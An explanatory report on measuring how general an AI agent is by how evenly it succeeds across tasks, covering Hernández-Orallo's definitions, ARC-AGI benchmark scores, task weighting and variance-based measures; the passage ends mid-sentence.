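# Measuring an agent's generality by how evenly it succeeds across tasks

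## What it means to call an agent general, and why two opposite agents both qualify

In artificial intelligence and the study of minds, an agent is anything that acts to reach a result, such as a person, a rat in a maze, or a program that plays video games. Researchers call an agent general when it succeeds at many different tasks. The G in AGI (artificial general intelligence) stands for "general" in this sense, and psychologists have argued for more than a century about whether people have a general intelligence at all. To measure generality, a researcher needs a set of tasks (the task battery), a score for each agent on each task, and a rule for judging from those scores how general an agent is.

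The response matrix is a table of scores with one row per agent and one column per task. The entry $R_{i,j}$ is the score of agent $i$ on task $j$, from 0 (the worst possible) to 1 (the best possible). A score of 0.8, for example, might mean that the agent succeeded on four attempts in five. A row's level is the agent's average score, and its evenness is how close the agent's scores are to one another, whatever their average.

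In everyday talk about generality, people conflate the two. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) criticize a common definition of AGI as an AI that can do everything a human can do, and ask whether humans are truly general. *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, uses the term more loosely, as a matter of degree. By that usage, people are immensely more general than Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, even though they cannot match the best chess programs at chess.

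Neither usage includes a way to measure generality. An agent's average result across tasks is a poor measure, though it is the obvious one. The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo (2019) notes in *AI Generality and Spearman’s Law of Diminishing Returns* that AI benchmarks had been growing to dozens or hundreds of tasks, partly to stop developers from building for a single one. But an agent can still beat the best existing methods on average by specialising in a subset of the tasks and improving on none of the others. A higher average may therefore come from a collection of specialised tricks.

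### The definition and its consequence

Hernández-Orallo therefore defined a general agent as one that has "similar success (either usually good or usually bad)" across a broad variety of tasks. He points out that both perfect and consistently poor performance imply generality under this definition. A perfect agent, with the top score on every task, and a calamitous agent, with the bottom score on every task, are both completely general and differ only in ability.

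Hernández-Orallo had made a similar point three years earlier, in *Is Spearman’s Law of Diminishing Returns (SLODR) Meaningful for Artificial Agents?* (2016), where he wrote that a random agent "is completely general, but not intelligent" and noted that two equally general systems may differ in ability. The random agent is a slightly worse example than the calamitous agent, which scores evenly on any set of tasks. Guessing gives even scores only if all the tasks are equally guessable, and a guesser gets about half of yes/no questions right but a quarter of those with four options.

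The paradox would remain if he had chosen different words. Evenness compares an agent's scores with one another, so an agent whose scores are all the same is perfectly even, whether the common value is 1, 0 or 0.37. The problem is worse with pass/fail tasks, where an agent gets full marks for generality only if it passes every task or fails every task.

Nobody would call a system that fails at everything general, but it counts as general under a formula that measures only evenness, and such uniform failure is not unusual. Hernández-Orallo's 2019 paper uses data from a 2015 competition for programs that play video games they have not encountered before. Some of the game levels defeated all 23 entrants. On a battery made up of those levels alone, every entrant would fail every task and therefore count as completely general.

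### Five example agents

Five rows of scores are enough to try out any proposed measure. The even and gapped rows come from *I.G.*, Hernández-Orallo's (2018) research report on generality. The other three are simple constructions.

| Agent | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Mean | Best score minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Calamitous | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0 |
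| Even | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Gapped | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Savant | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 1 |

The even and gapped agents have the same mean, 0.8, but Hernández-Orallo says that the even one intuitively seems more general, and most people would probably agree. The even agent can more or less do every task in the battery, while the gapped agent fails at one. However, the gapped agent scores higher on the other four. If the scores are success rates, the even agent fails about one attempt in five on every task, and nobody can predict which attempt will fail. The gapped agent's failures are all on one task, which a user who knows about them can avoid. Dependability on the tasks an agent can do is a different virtue from generality, and a measure of generality need not reward it.

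The last column shows that the paradox also affects agents well between the extremes. The gapped agent can do four tasks in five and the savant can do one in five, yet they are equally uneven, because swapping success and failure in the gapped agent's row produces the savant's row, apart from the order of the tasks. A rule that excluded the calamitous agent, such as one saying that no agent with a mean of zero counts as general, would not change this.

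Researchers often turn graded scores into passes and fails, and the choice of pass mark can change how general an agent appears. Hernández-Orallo converts scores this way in the 2018 report, where he gives 70% as an example of a pass mark. At 70%, the even agent passes every task, so its row is identical to the perfect agent's. At 80%, it passes tasks 1, 3 and 4 and fails the other two. At 90%, it fails every task, so its row is identical to the calamitous agent's. Judged by evenness alone, the same agent is completely general at 70% and 90% but not at 80%.

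### The second-best agent and the savant

In his 2019 paper, Hernández-Orallo wanted a definition of generality for the agents between perfect and calamitous, rather than the two extremes, and especially for those that are reasonably good at all tasks but not necessarily perfect at any. He calls such agents "second-best" at everything and contrasts them with "idiots savants", which are the best at a very specific range of things.

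According to *Savant Syndrome*, a web page from De Montfort University, the physician J. Langdon Down coined the clinical term "idiot savant" in 1887, joining a word that then meant low intelligence to one from the French *savoir*, to know. The condition is now called savant syndrome. The medical review *The savant syndrome* (2009) describes it as an "island of genius" in a person with a serious mental disability. In this report, "savant" means only an agent that is excellent at a few tasks and poor at the rest, and implies nothing about disability.

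The even agent exemplifies the second-best agent. With the perfect agent in the table, it isn't the best at any task, but it isn't poor at any either. "Second-best" doesn't really refer to rank, though. An agent might come fifth at every task in a strong field and still be what Hernández-Orallo has in mind. And if the perfect agent is removed from the table, the even agent becomes the best at task 3 only because all the others fail it.

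What counts is being reasonably good at every task, and that is a claim about level as much as evenness. The calamitous agent is as even as an agent can be and is nobody's idea of second-best. So the definition and the case that motivated it do not quite fit together: the definition asks for similar scores, while the second-best agent has similar scores *and* a floor under them. Much of the difficulty in measuring generality comes from that missing floor. (Whether being second-best is worth more than being a savant is a separate question from which of the two is more general.)

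Savants are familiar in AI, because researchers who go after one previously unattainable problem, such as Go or self-driving cars, commonly end up with very specialised systems. Hernández-Orallo describes a tradition of seeking human or superhuman level at one task "while being calamitous for other tasks". The philosophy paper *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* builds on the philosopher Susan Schneider's concept of "savant AI" and predicts that systems will be superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others. It also predicts surprising errors inside a domain where the system is otherwise superhuman. This is a problem for a response matrix, because a single column for mathematics, for example, would average the superhuman results and the errors into one middling score.

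### Generality, generalisation and the general factor

Generality differs from generalisation, which in machine learning means applying what a system has learned to new data. A spam filter that learned from last year's mail and sorts this year's correctly generalises well, but it does only one task. By contrast, Hernández-Orallo discusses "big switch" agents, which detect what kind of problem they face and pass it to a specialised subprogram. Such an agent can succeed across a broad set of tasks even if none of its subprograms carries anything over to another's problems. He accepts that these systems are no longer specific.

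The two ideas overlap in practice. He argues that a switch with a ready-made solution for each task would be impractical once the range of tasks is very wide, so an agent with enough breadth will have to learn. How general an agent looks also depends on whether its row in the matrix represents a learning method or one trained copy. In 2015 researchers reported a learning method that performed well over a collection of Atari video games, although the resulting systems had to relearn from scratch when a game changed slightly. The method's row shows breadth, but the row for a single copy trained on one game would look like the savant's.

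The general factor is different from an agent's generality. Psychologists infer it from the correlations between tests over many people, so it is a property of a population and a test battery together. Hernández-Orallo points out in the 2018 report that a person can score high on it and still fail systematically at some specific subset of tasks.

### Four ways to answer the paradox

One response is to accept that the calamitous agent is completely general and to report its level, zero, alongside its generality. Evenness and level would then be separate measurements, just as flatness and altitude are for a plain, which can be flat at sea level or at 4,000 metres. Hernández-Orallo has some sympathy with this separation, and complains in the 2018 report that the phrase "general intelligence" conflates magnitude and distribution. But the separation works only if the evenness figure carries information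 that the level does not. On pass/fail tasks the usual figure, the variance, carries none, because the fraction of passes already determines it. Two numbers also give no ranking when one agent has the higher level and the other is more even, so anyone choosing between them needs a further argument about which matters more.

The natural alternative is a single score with level built in. It would have to rank the perfect agent highest and the calamitous agent lowest, which the plain mean already does. But the mean cannot distinguish the even agent from the gapped one, so the score must also include a penalty for unevenness, and somebody has to decide how large. The size of that penalty determines whether an agent that scores 0.7 on all five tasks ranks above the gapped agent, whose mean is 0.8, and whether an agent that scores 0.5 or 0.3 on every task does too. Any formula of this type settles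 these comparisons, even if its author never considered them.

Hernández-Orallo's own proposal in the 2018 report is to call an agent general if it solves a wide range of tasks up to a given difficulty. An agent with limited resources should be expected to do better on easy tasks than on hard ones, so nearly equal scores on a battery of mixed difficulty would be, as he puts it, "simply unnatural". Whether the gapped agent is general then depends on how hard task 3 is. If task 3 is the hardest in the battery, the agent has solved everything up to its limit and has no gap. If it is the easiest, the agent strangely fails it while solving harder ones. Even the savant might be general in a small way if task 1 is the easiest.

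This approach needs a measure of difficulty for every task, preferably one that doesn't depend on the scores of the agent being judged. It also may not exclude the calamitous agent, which solves nothing. That agent's limit lies below the easiest task, so it has no tasks within its limit to fail and could still count as general.

The remaining option is to study a group of agents instead of judging them one at a time. Psychologists ask whether the people who do well on one test also do well on the others, and we can ask the same about AI systems. Hernández-Orallo took this approach in the 2019 paper, partly because he found it misleading to compare the evenness of two agents with very different levels. The approach requires a population, and it is far from clear which AI systems belong in one. The entrants in a competition, for example, are only the systems that people chose to submit. The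 systems' scores must also differ from one another, or there is nothing to correlate. The hardest requirement is a way to draw conclusions about a single agent from results for the group. Even if the systems that do well on one task strongly tend to do well on the others, one system in a hundred could still have a row like the gapped agent's, and a buyer considering that system wants to know about task 3.

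## Choosing the tasks and their weights

The battery has to be chosen before any formula for evenness, because an agent is "perfect" or "calamitous" only on a particular battery. The gapped agent scores 1 on every task except task 3. It would be perfect on a battery without task 3 and calamitous on a battery containing only task 3.

### Tests that are too hard or too easy

A floor effect occurs when a test is so hard for the agents taking it that their scores bunch at the bottom, and a ceiling effect occurs when it is so easy that they bunch at the top. Both effects can hide large differences between agents, and they also make agents look more even across tasks than they are.

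The ARC-AGI benchmarks, a series of puzzle tests from the ARC Prize Foundation, have shown both effects. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) lists seven systems' scores on the first two versions of the test. The scores ranged from 17% to 56% on the first version and from 0.9% to 3.0% on the second, where the system that had come last on the first version beat two of the others. According to the paper, scores below 5% should not be treated as meaningful, because incidental pattern matches can produce them.

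The third version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small video games without instructions, in which the player has to work out both the goal and how to reach it. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the best frontier model at the March 2026 release, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra played through the "Standard harness", software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game, and that lets the model carry forward notes of its own choosing. The March set-up carried forward the model's whole previous reply, so the two conditions are similar but perhaps not identical, and any difference between them would explain little of the rise in score.

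Neither figure is the share of games solved. For each level that an agent completes, the scorers compare $a$, the number of actions it took, with $h$, a human baseline:

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

An agent that needs ten times as many actions as the baseline therefore gets 1% for the level. Later levels also count for more. In a game with five levels, the first carries 1/15 of the weight and the last 5/15. If all 55 games in the set had five levels, an agent that matched the human baseline on the first level of four games and completed no other levels would score about 0.5%.

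Astra scored 99.9%, close to the ceiling, on the same set under a second harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize ran Astra at six settings for how much reasoning it does. The scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% under the Standard harness and from 96.7% to 99.9% under the second. The amount of reasoning may matter less once a model can keep its earlier work, but these scores are weak evidence for that because even the lowest under the second harness is only 3.3 points below the maximum. The scoring formula also limits what the test can measure, because it stops giving additional credit when $h/a$ reaches 1.15. At its highest setting under the second harness, Astra used an average of 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline.

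A score at the bottom of the scale can also reflect the set-up more than the agent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard got past the first level. With OpenAI's own harness, which retains reasoning in much the same way, its GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels. OpenAI stands to benefit from this, but the result fits what happened to Astra.

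In one of the foundation's own experiments, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% on two games without a harness. With a harness that researchers had built after studying a few of the public games, it scored 97.1% on one and still 0.0% on the other. Judged by evenness alone, Opus 4.6 was completely general on these two games without the harness, because its scores were equal, and became less general when the harness raised one of them.

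### Why test designers cut off both ends

An item that everybody passes or everybody fails adds the same amount to every score, so it can't help to rank anyone. Its results also don't vary, so they can't be correlated with results on other items. Most test designers drop such items. In his analysis of video-game levels, Hernández-Orallo kept the ones that every entrant failed, but only by adding a tiny random number to all the results.

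Suppose a test has 100 items, of which every agent in the trial group passes 40 and none passes another 30. The designer drops both groups and keeps the remaining 30 items. An agent that passed only the 40 easy items used to score 0.40 and now scores 0. An agent that passed everything except the 30 impossible items used to score 0.70 and now scores 1. The trimmed test can't distinguish the first agent from a new one that fails all 100 items, or the second from a new one that passes all 100.

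Discarding easy items is sensible when ranking people who resemble the trial group, but it is a bad way to find out how general an unfamiliar agent is, because an otherwise strong system might fail items that everybody else finds trivial.

The ARC-AGI-3 designers also excluded games that were too hard for people or too easy to beat by chance. They considered a game only if at least two of the ten people who tried it finished every level, and they wanted random play to beat a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts, except in tutorial levels. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore partly reflects how the designers chose them. It also applies to humans as a group, because different people may have finished different games and no single tester need have finished them all.

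### Judging an agent on every possible task

Even if we judge an agent on every possible task, somebody still has to decide how much each task counts, and the agent's measured generality depends on that decision.

In a very small example, each task is a hidden sequence of three binary digits. The agent sees the first two and has to guess the third. There are eight possible sequences, all weighted equally. After seeing 00, the agent might be facing 000 or 001. Guessing 0 passes the first task and fails the second, and guessing 1 does the opposite. The same is true for the other three openings, so an agent with any fixed rule passes exactly four of the eight tasks.

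No agent in this world can be perfect or fail at everything, because a wrong guess on one sequence is a right guess on its twin. Only an agent that guesses by tossing a coin has the same expected score on every task, which is 0.5.

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in the 1990s, extend this reasoning to search and learning methods in general. If all outcomes are equally likely, no method does better than any other on average. Hernández-Orallo points out that a general-purpose system would then be impossible, and the concept of general intelligence would be empty.

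The weak point of the theorems is that they count all sequences equally, which amounts to assuming that the digits seen so far carry no information about the next one. Almost all long sequences are patternless, since fewer than one in a thousand can be produced by a program more than ten digits shorter than the sequence. An average over all of them is therefore mostly an average over noise, on which nobody should expect any agent to do well. The theorems are correct, but they have little bearing on a world with regular patterns, such as the sun rising every morning.

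### Counting simpler tasks for more

The alternative is to represent each task by a computer program that generates it. There are infinitely many programs, so they cannot all have the same positive weight. A universal distribution, which Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s, gives more weight to tasks that shorter programs can generate.

In the three-digit world, suppose 000 and 111 have a weight of 1/4 each because they are the simplest, and the other six sequences have a weight of 1/12 each. These weights are only for illustration, since program length means little for three digits. An agent that always repeats the last digit passes 000, 111, 011 and 100, and scores 2/3. An agent that always guesses the opposite passes the other four and scores 1/3. Both agents pass four sequences, so the first is better in general only because of the weights.

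Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter turned this idea into a measure of "universal intelligence" in 2007:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent and $\mu$ is an environment, which we treat as a task. $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1. $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the agent's expected total reward in $\mu$, which serves as a score in the response matrix. $K(\mu)$ is the length in binary digits of the shortest program that produces $\mu$, and each extra digit halves the environment's weight. $\Upsilon(\pi)$, the Greek letter upsilon, is the resulting weighted sum.

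Even with these weights, no agent performs perfectly across all of $E$, because one environment may give reward only if the agent's first move is left, and another only if it is right.

No procedure can compute $K$ in every case, so anyone who uses the formula has to approximate it. The length of a program also depends on the programming language, so the choice of language affects the results. A language with a built-in command for chess makes chess a very simple environment, and the measure then rates chess-playing agents as correspondingly more intelligent. *If Anyone Builds It* cites Legg and Hutter's definition in a note but still reports having no way to quantify challenges and environments that would make generality a formal concept.

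It isn't obvious that simple tasks should count for more. ARC-AGI-3 gives simpler levels less weight, because an agent might pass the opening level by luck. A task that is simple to describe may also be hard to solve, and the reverse. The rules of Go fit on a page, but playing it well is very hard, while a long and complicated form may need only a tick in the first box.

Hernández-Orallo prefers to weight solutions rather than tasks. His "policy-general intelligence" counts every solution at a given difficulty equally and adds up the results over a range of difficulties. Suppose that ten tasks are equally difficult, that one trick solves eight of them, and that the other two each need a trick of their own. An agent that knows only the first trick scores 0.8 if we count tasks and 1/3 if we count solutions. Counting solutions seems clearly better if the aim is to stop an agent from looking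 broad because the designer included many tasks with the same solution. But it requires a difficulty scale and a decision about how much each difficulty counts.

### What weights do to the example agents

All these schemes produce a weighted average or something close to it. If the five tasks have weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/16, the savant, which solves only task 1, scores 0.5. An agent that solves every task except task 1 also scores 0.5, as does an agent that scores 0.5 on every task. These three agents differ about as much in evenness as agents can, but they tie because a weighted sum measures overall success.

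The table adds the results for equal weights and for the same weights in reverse order, so that task 5 counts for half.

| Agent | Equal weights | Task 1 counts for half | Task 5 counts for half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Calamitous | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Even | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Gapped | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Savant | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| Savant's opposite | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.94 |

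Changing the weights doesn't affect the averages of the perfect and calamitous agents and barely affects the even agent's, but it can move the savant's almost anywhere. A weighted average always lies between an agent's worst and best scores, so changing the weights can't move it by more than the gap between them. Recomputing a published average with different weights is therefore an easy way to check for unevenness. If the average moves a lot, the agent is uneven across the battery, but if it doesn't, the agent may still be uneven in a way those weights didn't reveal.

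Changing the tasks in an index can greatly change models' scores. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis, a company that combines several benchmarks into one score for AI models, gave a large share of its index to secret and deliberately ambiguous tasks. Chinese open systems fell by tens of percent from one day to the next, according to *Google má opět nejlepší AI na světě* in the Czech newspaper Hospodářské noviny. Harder tasks alone would lower everyone's score, but the newspaper adds that the new mix suits expensive American models. So the old ranking depended at least partly on the old choice of tasks.

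### How grouping changes evenness

Unlike weighting, grouping tasks changes an agent's row of scores. Suppose an agent answers twelve questions, three each on algebra, geometry, reading and spelling, and gets all the algebra and reading questions right and all the others wrong. With one column per subject, its row is 1, 0, 1, 0, which is as uneven as a row can be. If the designer merges the columns into mathematics and language, the same answers give the row 0.5, 0.5, which is perfectly even.

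I can't see a neutral way to decide how finely to divide the questions into columns. Nearly every agent looks uneven when each question has its own column, and none does when all the questions share one. Anyone making a claim about evenness needs to state how they grouped the questions, and preferably also report the result under another reasonable grouping.

Splitting a domain also distorts the level. If the savant's one good task is chess, and the designer splits it into columns for openings, middlegames, endgames and fast games, the savant passes four columns out of eight. Its mean rises from 0.2 to 0.5 although it has learned nothing.

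### Checking a battery

The ARC-AGI-3 designers tested for this sort of double counting by asking whether one program could solve two games while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If two games each needed a 100-line solution, and a single program of 100 lines or fewer could solve both, the games were probably too alike. Most test designers won't have solution programs to compare, but they can still ask whether two tasks require the same trick.

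The tasks should also be new to the agent. The foundation released a program that scores 100% on all 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games by replaying recorded human play, which gives no reason to expect it to succeed on other tasks. Keeping the test questions secret helps, but a developer can still generate millions of similar questions and train on those. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on an earlier version, the model's reasoning used the correct ARC code for turning numbers into colours, which the prompt had not mentioned. *ARC-AGI-3* treats this as strong evidence that ARC data was well represented in the model, and recommends that secret tasks differ in kind from the public ones.

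A long list of tasks doesn't guarantee breadth. Every ARC-AGI-3 game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, uses no language, and has fixed rules and a definite goal. ARC Prize acknowledges that this format is tightly bounded and does not claim that Astra's 99.9% makes it AGI. For a claim about generality, the 55 games in that set might reasonably count as one domain.

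## Measuring the spread of one agent's scores

The usual way to measure how far apart a set of numbers lies is the variance. For one row of the response matrix, take the difference between each score and the row's mean, square the differences and average the squares:

$$\sigma_i^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left(R_{i,j}-m_i\right)^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of tasks and $m_i$ is the mean score of agent $i$. Squaring makes one large gap from the mean count for more than several small ones. The standard deviation, $\sigma_i$, is the square root of the variance and has the same units as the scores. A high variance means low evenness, so in the 2018 report Hernández-Orallo considers the reciprocal, $1/\sigma_i^2$, as a simple measure of "regularity".

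The gapped agent's mean score is 0.8. Four of its five scores are 0.2 above the mean and one is 0.8 below it, so the squared differences add up to 0.80 and the variance is 0.80 / 5 = 0.16.

| Agent | Mean | Variance | Standard deviation | Reciprocal of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | infinite |
| Calamitous | 0.00 | 0 | 0 | infinite |
| Even | 0.80 | 0.002 | 0.045 | 500 |
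| Gapped | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 6.25 |
| Savant | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 6.25 |

Unlike the mean, the variance distinguishes the even agent from the gapped one. But the gapped agent still has the same variance as the savant, because swapping successes and failures reverses the sign of each difference from the mean without changing its size.

The reciprocal of the variance ranks agents in the same order but exaggerates small differences. An agent that scores 0.80 on four tasks and 0.81 on the fifth has a reciprocal of 62,500, which is 125 times the even agent's, even though the two differ only slightly in generality.

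In *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) survey how researchers test agents built on language models, and recommend reporting the standard deviation across task categories next to the overall score. In their example, an agent scores 43.1% overall, but 61.3% on forum discussions and 14.6% on content management. They define generalizability as consistently *high* performance, which requires a minimum score, but the standard deviation measures only how much the scores vary. As they acknowledge, it cannot distinguish an agent that scores 10% on everything from one that scores 85% on everything.

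Their formula also measures each score's difference from the weighted overall score instead of the plain mean, so the weights affect the evenness figure. If task 1 counts for half, the savant's overall score is 0.5 and each of its scores is 0.5 away from that. Its standard deviation rises from 0.4 to 0.5 even though its scores have not changed.

### Scale and units

In the 2019 paper, Hernández-Orallo compares an agent that scores 3, 3, 2 and 3 on four tasks with one that scores 6, 6, 4 and 6. He sees no more variability in the second agent's scores, which are double the first's, but their variance is 0.75, compared with 0.1875 for the first agent's.

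Whether the rows are equally even depends on what the numbers mean. If the second agent's scores are in half-points and the first's are in points, the two agents' results are identical, and a measure that gives them different values is wrong. If both rows are marks out of ten, the second agent's score on its weak task is two marks below its other scores, while the first agent's is only one mark below. Someone who cares more about differences than proportions could reasonably call the second agent less even.

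Scores on different tasks are also hard to compare, because 0.8 may be routine on one task and a record on another. One option is to standardise each task's scores by subtracting the average of all the agents on that task and dividing by their standard deviation. Each standardised score then measures how far an agent is above or below the average for that task.

Standardising makes an agent's evenness depend on how the other agents perform. If we standardise the five example agents against one another, the perfect agent's variance rises from 0 to 0.07, because its success on task 3 puts it further ahead of the others than its success on task 1, which most of them also pass. The calamitous agent's variance rises to 0.15. Standardising therefore separates the two extremes, but only because of the other agents in the table, and a different set could reverse the order.

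Hernández-Orallo computed variances from standardised scores for the 2015 video-game competition, in which 23 programs attempted 245 game levels. The most capable programs tended to have the highest variances, though one might have expected theirs to be low, like those of programs that fail nearly everything. He avoids comparing agents at very different levels of ability partly because the distribution of scores is lopsided.

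Standardising can produce this pattern by itself. If one program in 23 always beats a level and the rest never do, the winner's standardised score is 4.7 and everyone else's is -0.2. An able program collects several scores like 4.7 and looks uneven, while a weak one gets mostly small negative scores and looks even. Standardising also distorts the levels that nobody beat, where scores differ only by the tiny random numbers he added. It makes those differences as large as the real ones on other levels.

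He considers the comparison fair for programs at about the same level. In his example, two entrants had similar average results, but one had a smaller variance and therefore seemed more general.

### Pass/fail scores and the ends of the scale

On pass/fail tasks the variance has a worse problem. Suppose an agent passes a fraction $p$ of the tasks, so that its mean is also $p$. Each pass lies $1-p$ above the mean and each failure lies $p$ below it:

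$$\sigma^2 = p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$$

The variance depends only on $p$, not on which tasks the agent failed. It is 0.09 for an agent that passes 10 tasks out of 100, 0.25 for one that passes 50, and 0.09 again for one that passes 90. By this measure, an agent that learns one task after another becomes less general until it can do half of them, then more general with each further task.

Graded scores avoid this only in part. A score between 0 and 1 is never smaller than its own square, so the average of the squared scores is at most $m$, the mean. The variance equals the average of the squares minus $m^2$, which gives an upper limit:

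$$\sigma^2 \le m - m^2 = m(1-m)$$

The variance of an agent's scores reaches its limit only if every score is 0 or 1. The limit is 0.25 at a mean of 0.5 but 0.0196 at a mean of 0.98. An agent with a mean near 0 or 1 must therefore have fairly even scores.

Suppose two agents each attempt 100 tasks, scored from 0 to 1. The first scores 1 on 98 tasks and 0 on the other two, so its variance is 0.0196. The second scores 0.35 on half the tasks and 0.65 on the rest, so its variance is 0.0225. The first agent therefore counts as more even, although it fails completely at two tasks and the second fails completely at none.

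### Two repairs

The coefficient of variation divides the standard deviation by the mean. It is 0.157 for both 3, 3, 2, 3 and 6, 6, 4, 6, so doubling every score doesn't change it. Normalised variance divides the variance by the largest value possible at the same mean, which is $m(1-m)$ for scores between 0 and 1 with mean $m$.

| Agent | Coefficient of variation | Normalised variance |
|---|---|---|
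| Perfect | 0 | 0/0 (undefined) |
| Calamitous | 0/0 (undefined) | 0/0 (undefined) |
| Even | 0.056 | 0.0125 |
| Gapped | 0.5 | 1 |
| Savant | 2 | 1 |

On pass/fail tasks, the coefficient of variation equals $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, which again depends only on the mean. It looks like the better repair in this table because it ranks the perfect agent first, followed by the even, gapped and savant agents, and leaves the calamitous agent unranked. But it separates the gapped agent from the savant only because one passes more tasks, which the means already show.

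The order also depends on whether we record successes or failures. Failure rates carry the same information as success rates, but if we use them instead, the gapped agent's coefficient becomes 2 and the savant's becomes 0.5. The calamitous agent's coefficient becomes 0, and the perfect agent's becomes undefined.

Hernández-Orallo points out another problem with negative scores. The coefficient makes sense only on a scale with a true zero, such as length, where 0 means none at all. If a game awards 1 for a win and -1 for a loss, the gapped agent's coefficient is 1.33 and the savant's is -1.33, but unevenness can't be negative. Standardised scores always have this problem, because the average agent has a mean of about 0 and half the agents may fall below it.

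Normalised variance is the same whether it is calculated from success rates or failure rates. It also corrects the comparison on 100 tasks, giving 1, the maximum, to the agent with two complete failures and 0.09 to the agent that scores 0.35 or 0.65. The gapped agent and the savant still tie, which is defensible because each is as uneven as its mean allows. On pass/fail tasks, however, every agent gets 1 unless it passes everything or fails everything, so dividing by the limit adds no information.

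Doubling an agent's scores changes its normalised variance. Scores of 3, 3, 2 and 3 out of ten give 0.009, while 6, 6, 4 and 6 give 0.030. No other formula would avoid this, because the two demands conflict. For example, multiplying the scores of an agent that gets 1, 0, 0.5, 1 and 0 by 0.4 gives 0.4, 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0, so its failure rates become 0.6, 1, 0.8, 0.6 and 1. Multiplying those failure rates by 0.25 and converting them back to success rates gives 0.85, 0.75, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.75, which are the even agent's scores. A measure that ignored proportional changes in both successes and failures would therefore have to call these two agents equally even. A designer has to give up one of the demands, and for scores between 0 and 1 it seems better to give up the one about doubling.

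### Why "undefined" is a better verdict on the extremes

Normalised variance has a simple interpretation when each score is a success rate over many attempts. Count every attempt as 1 or 0 and pool them all. The variance of the pooled attempts is $m(1-m)$, and it splits exactly into two parts:

$$m(1-m) = \sigma^2 + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} R_j(1-R_j)$$

The first term in the sum comes from differences between tasks, and the second comes from mixed results on the same task. Normalised variance is the first term's share of the total. For the even agent, the split is 0.16 = 0.002 + 0.158, so normalised variance is 1.25%. For the gapped agent, it is 0.16 = 0.16 + 0, so normalised variance is 100%.

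The perfect and calamitous agents' scores do not vary, so the share of variation that lies between tasks is undefined, and reporting it as zero would be misleading. An agent with a mean of 0 or 1 must have even scores, so their evenness is no evidence of anything beyond the mean. Calling either agent "fully general" would wrongly present that evenness as an achievement.

Calling the result undefined also suggests testing the perfect agent on harder tasks and the agent that fails every task on easier ones. The perfect agent doesn't get the good mark that most people would want to give it, but its mean of 1 already shows that it succeeded at everything in the battery.

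This verdict applies only to the exact extremes. An agent that scores 0.01 on every task has a normalised variance of 0, the best possible, even though it is hardly better than the calamitous agent. An evaluation therefore has to report the overall level of the scores alongside their evenness, or combine the two in a single formula, such as a generalised mean (an average that can give extra weight to low scores).

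A measured variance also contains noise. Hernández-Orallo asks whether the variance comes from unreliable measurement, from instability in the agent, or from the agent really doing much better at some problems than others. He avoids the noise by using expected scores, which are averages over unlimited attempts, but real data come from a limited number of attempts. If an agent has the same true success rate on every task of a large battery and makes $K$ attempts at each, chance alone produces a normalised variance of about $1/K$. With five attempts per task, as in the video-game data, a figure of 0.2 is therefore no evidence of unevenness. Reducing the noise to the even agent's 0.0125 would take about 80 attempts per task.

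### Stability across runs

An agent is stable if it gets the same result every time it attempts the same task, however it does on other tasks. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested language-model agents on two benchmarks, one of general assistant work and one of simulated customer service. They ran each task five times and computed what they call outcome consistency:

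$$C_{\text{out}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(2p_t-1\right)^2$$

Here $T$ is the number of tasks and $p_t$ is the fraction of runs on task $t$ that succeeded. Since $(2p-1)^2 = 1 - p(1-p)/0.25$, the formula divides the variance of each task's runs by 0.25, the largest variance pass/fail results can have, and subtracts the result from 1. A task the agent always passes or always fails contributes 1, and a task it passes half the time contributes 0.

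The February 2026 preprint used a different formula, which divided each task's variance by $p_t(1-p_t)$ to keep consistency separate from ability. For pass/fail runs, $p_t(1-p_t)$ is itself the variance, apart from a correction for the small number of runs, so the division leaves only a constant. With five runs, every task with mixed results got -0.25, whether the agent had passed one run or four. A later version replaces the formula and acknowledges the mistake.

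The preprint's formula also added a tiny number to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, which turns 0/0 into 0. That is harmless in a measure of stability, because an agent that always fails a task is stable on it. In a measure of evenness, the same addition would rate an agent that fails every task as fully general instead of leaving its score undefined.

If we treat the example agents' scores as success rates, the even agent's outcome consistency is 0.37 and the other four agents all get 1. This is no accident. Substituting the split of the variance into the formula gives

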